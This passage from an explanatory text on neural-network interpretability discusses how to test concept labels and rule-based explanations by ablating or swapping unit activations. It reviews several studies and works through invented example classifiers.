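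Huang and colleagues also chose neurons by their labels when they copied activations between inputs in a language model, GPT-2 XL. For example, given the words "The year after 2023 is", the model should continue with 2024. They also ran the model on the same sentence with the year 2000 and copied a neuron's activation from that run into the 2023 run. If the neuron encodes the year, the answer should change to 2001. They tested numbers, verbs, places and expressions of time, always on tasks that the model solves without error.

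They found no task in which swapping a single neuron reliably changed the answer, so they swapped groups of neurons chosen in three ways: by labels that mentioned the concept, by activations that correlated with the concept's words, and at random. Neurons chosen by label did about as well as random ones on most tasks. For numbers, they did better than random ones but far worse than those chosen by correlation.

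The comparison rules out the explanation that the layer does not matter. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that correlated best with the concept, which is still hundreds of neurons, accounted for 80% of the layer's effect. The relevant neurons therefore existed, but the labels were on the wrong ones. Language models may spread concepts more widely than image networks do, and these results don't show that "crowd" or "grass" would fail the same test. They do show that a label with a high score still needs to be tested by intervening on the units.

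### Masking the units that appear in rules

In *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024) use ablation to test CoReX, a method that explains image networks with rules. CoReX traces each output back through the network to find which units of the last convolutional layer contributed to it. It then learns rules about those units and their positions, such as "the spout is to the right of the handle" for a teapot. In the network, the researchers first set only the units with low relevance to zero, then set the units named in the rules to zero as well.

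| Task | Fidelity of the rules | Extra units masked | F1 without extra masking | F1 with extra masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or scrambled faces, training images | 98.6% | 44 | 0.992 | 0.299 |
| Correct or scrambled faces, test images | 99.8% | 31 | 0.992 | 0.669 |
| Female or male faces, test images | 99.8% | 10 | 0.871 | 0.808 |
| Teapots or vases, training images | 99.7% | 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
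| Tumorous or healthy tissue, test images | 99.8% | 7 | 0.937 | 0.937 |

Fidelity was almost perfect in every task, yet masking the units in the rules greatly reduced performance in one task and did not reduce it in another. The network that separates teapots from vases evidently does not need the ten units in its rules to classify them correctly. Finzel and colleagues interpret the results as strong support for their rules, which seems too generous for the last two rows.

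The large drops may have occurred simply because removing 31 units pushed the network towards one answer. If the two classes are equally common, a network that labels every face "correct" has an F1 of 0.667, almost exactly the test score after masking. The main results also lack a control that masks the same number of other relevant units, which would show whether the units in the rules matter more than those. Masking also cannot test the relations in the rules. The rule is about where the spout is, but zeroing the "spout" unit removes the spout instead of moving it. A proper test would move the active part of the feature map to the other side of the handle.

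Even where F1 stayed the same, the network may have used the units. F1, like fidelity, depends only on the predicted class, so it doesn't change when the score for a teapot image drops from 0.99 to 0.6 and the image is still classified as a teapot. Recording the scores takes no extra computation.

### Clinicians' what-if questions

In *From explanation to intervention*, Ngan, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues (2024) built an interface around the rules for pleural effusion described earlier. A clinician sees the decision tree, the chest region linked to each unit, and the X-rays that produced each activation. The clinician can then ask what would happen if one unit in the tree were replaced with another, and the system returns new rules with their accuracy.

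Despite the title's mention of intervention, only the rule set changes here, and the network stays the same. The clinician can still learn from the results how interchangeable the units are. Fidelity was still 97.0% after the clinician's revision described earlier, and replacing one unit for the outline of the heart with another gave 96.8%.

Ngan and colleagues set some units to zero to see which ones the network needs. With only the 19% of units that they could link to a chest region left on, the network reached 94.3% accuracy, compared with 96.2% for the whole network. With random groups of the same size drawn from the remaining units, accuracy levelled off at about 78%, so the labelled units carry more information each. But with the labelled units off, the remaining units together still reached 93.0%.

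Either group can therefore nearly replace the other. A rule program written only with labelled units may describe one way the network can reach the diagnosis, but not the only way or even the main one. The regions still differ in importance. With the unlabelled units off, removing the units for the heart, the upper central chest or either lung root lowered accuracy to at least 4.5 points below the whole network's. Keeping only the units for the collarbones and the lower outer corners of the lungs gave 54.8% accuracy, little better than guessing. These tests removed groups of units, so they do not show that any single unit in the rules matters.

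### A matched test for a rule program

A more direct test makes the same change in the rules and in the network, and checks whether the outputs change in the same way. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) does something similar with models that control aircraft. It takes matched inputs, builds hybrids in which some concepts come from one input and some from the other, and passes them through the trained final part of the model. In a faithful model, concepts that should be inactive account for almost none of the effect on the output. The approach suits any model whose output is a function of its concept representations, including VGG16 if its last convolutional units are treated as concepts, since its dense layers compute the output from those units.

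For a rule program, the test has six steps:

1. Run held-out images through the network and the program. Save the true-or-false values and all the class scores.
2. Flip one condition, such as "crowd", and run the whole program again. Another rule may still give the same class.
3. Find a donor image in which the crowd unit has the opposite value but which otherwise resembles the first, for example with the same value for "grass".
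4. Copy the crowd unit's 49 pooled numbers from the donor and run the dense layers.
5. Compare the change in the network's output with the change in the program's.
6. Repeat with a donor in which the crowd unit has the same value as before, and with a unit that does not appear in the program.

With the same-value donor in step 6, one "true" feature map replaces another. A rule has only one value for "true", so this swap should not change the output. If it does, either the swap itself is disruptive or the network uses details that the rule leaves out, such as the crowd's position.

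The effect of an intervention should be measured on the network's scores before softmax, because after softmax a fall in one class's probability always raises others. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) shows the difference in a transformer that fills in digits on a puzzle board. On boards with two cells ready to fill, the researchers replaced the neurons for one cell with their mean. The score of that cell's correct digit fell by 11.4, while the score for the other cell rose by only 0.66. The probability of the first digit fell by 0.59, and most of that moved to the other cell even though its score had changed little. Comparing two predictions from one input is also a good control, since any general disruption would affect both.

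Here is what the test would find for "crowd and not grass → street" in the three invented classifiers and a fourth. The fourth has two crowd units, c and c′, and its score is max(c, c′) − g − 0.5. In the busy street, every unit except grass is active, and in the bare scene, none are. Scores above zero mean "street".

| | Crowd unit off in a busy street | Crowd unit on in a bare scene |
|---|---|---|
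| Rule program | street → not street | not street → street |
| Kerbs | 0.5 → 0.5 | −0.5 → −0.5 |
| Bollards | 0.5 → −0.5 | −0.5 → 0.5 |
| House fronts | 1.5 → 0.5 | −0.5 → 0.5 |
| Two crowd units | 0.5 → 0.5 | −0.5 → 0.5 |

Only the bollard classifier matches the program in both columns, although its label is wrong. Ablation alone, in the first column, does not distinguish the kerb classifier from the one with two crowd units, but switching the unit on does. The house-front classifier still outputs "street" after the ablation, but its score falls by a full point, so someone who recorded only the class would miss the effect.

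Researchers should report agreement between the network and the program separately for flips that change the program's output and flips that don't. The road-scene program uses 33 units, but its rules average about five conditions, so on a typical image about 28 of the 33 flips leave the program's output unchanged. A network in which no single unit mattered would therefore still match the program on roughly 85% of flips.

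### Reading the outcomes

In this invented example, someone runs the test on 300 street photographs for which the program's output depends on both conditions. "Crowd-related units" are the crowd unit and 11 others whose activations correlate with crowds.

| Change in the network | Program leaves "street" | Network leaves "street" |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd unit, true → false | 300 | 45 |
| Crowd unit, true → another true map | 0 | 9 |
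| A unit outside the program, true → false | 0 | 6 |
| Grass unit, false → true | 300 | 180 |
| All 12 crowd-related units, true → false | 300 | 210 |
| 12 random units outside the program, true → false | 0 | 24 |

The grass condition does fairly well. The crowd condition looks poor, since the network changes its answer in only 15% of cases, and 3% change even when the new map is also true. But switching off all 12 crowd-related units changes 70% of the answers, compared with 8% for 12 random units. The network therefore seems to use crowds through a group of redundant units, and the program should refer to that group rather than to one unit.

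A null result for a single unit is ambiguous until someone has tested the group of units that may share its feature. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that switching off a readable unit in a language model changed the loss by less than a thousandth of a nat. The paper attributes this to training that spreads each feature over many units, and recommends removing the feature's direction from the whole layer instead. That is sensible, but researchers could explain away any failed test by calling the unit redundant. This explanation is justified only if removing the group or direction has a clear effect and removing an equally large random one does not.

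Training also affects how redundant a network's units are. Zhou and colleagues trained a network while randomly switching off half of the units in its last convolutional layer at each step. Afterwards, no single unit in that layer mattered much to any class, but units in the layer before mattered more. The effects of single units are likely to be weak in a network trained this way, so it makes sense to check the previous layer too.

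The opposite result, a large change in output, can come from activations unlike any in training. If the training photographs show crowds only in streets, copying a crowd map into a desert scene creates a combination absent from training. The output still reflects how the network behaves, but it may differ from the output for a real photograph of people in a desert. It helps to take donor maps only from similar scenes, and to discard swaps that end up further from every real image's activations than real images are from each other. Real photographs of the unusual combinations that swaps are meant to imitate are better still. One example is the forest photograph with people and no grass, which both the network and the rules of Townsend and colleagues classified as a street.

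Finally, the output may change just as the rule predicts because of a signal that the label does not mention. The bollard classifier and the hospital marking labelled "lung opacity" would both pass the matched test, since it never looks at what is in the image. Here the two kinds of intervention have to work together:

1. Erase the crowd from a street photograph and record the fall in the score for "street".
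2. Run the edited photograph again, but give the crowd unit the feature map it had before the edit.
3. See how much of the fall this reverses.

If erasing the crowd lowers the score from 4.0 to 1.0, and restoring the unit's original activation raises it to 1.6, the unit accounts for 0.6 of the 3.0 points, or 20%. The rest of the crowd's influence reaches the output through other units. If the unit's activation hardly changes when the crowd is erased, the label is wrong, even if the unit affects the output. Image editing leaves traces that can also change the score, so a control edit should erase an object of similar size that the rule does not mention, such as a parked van.
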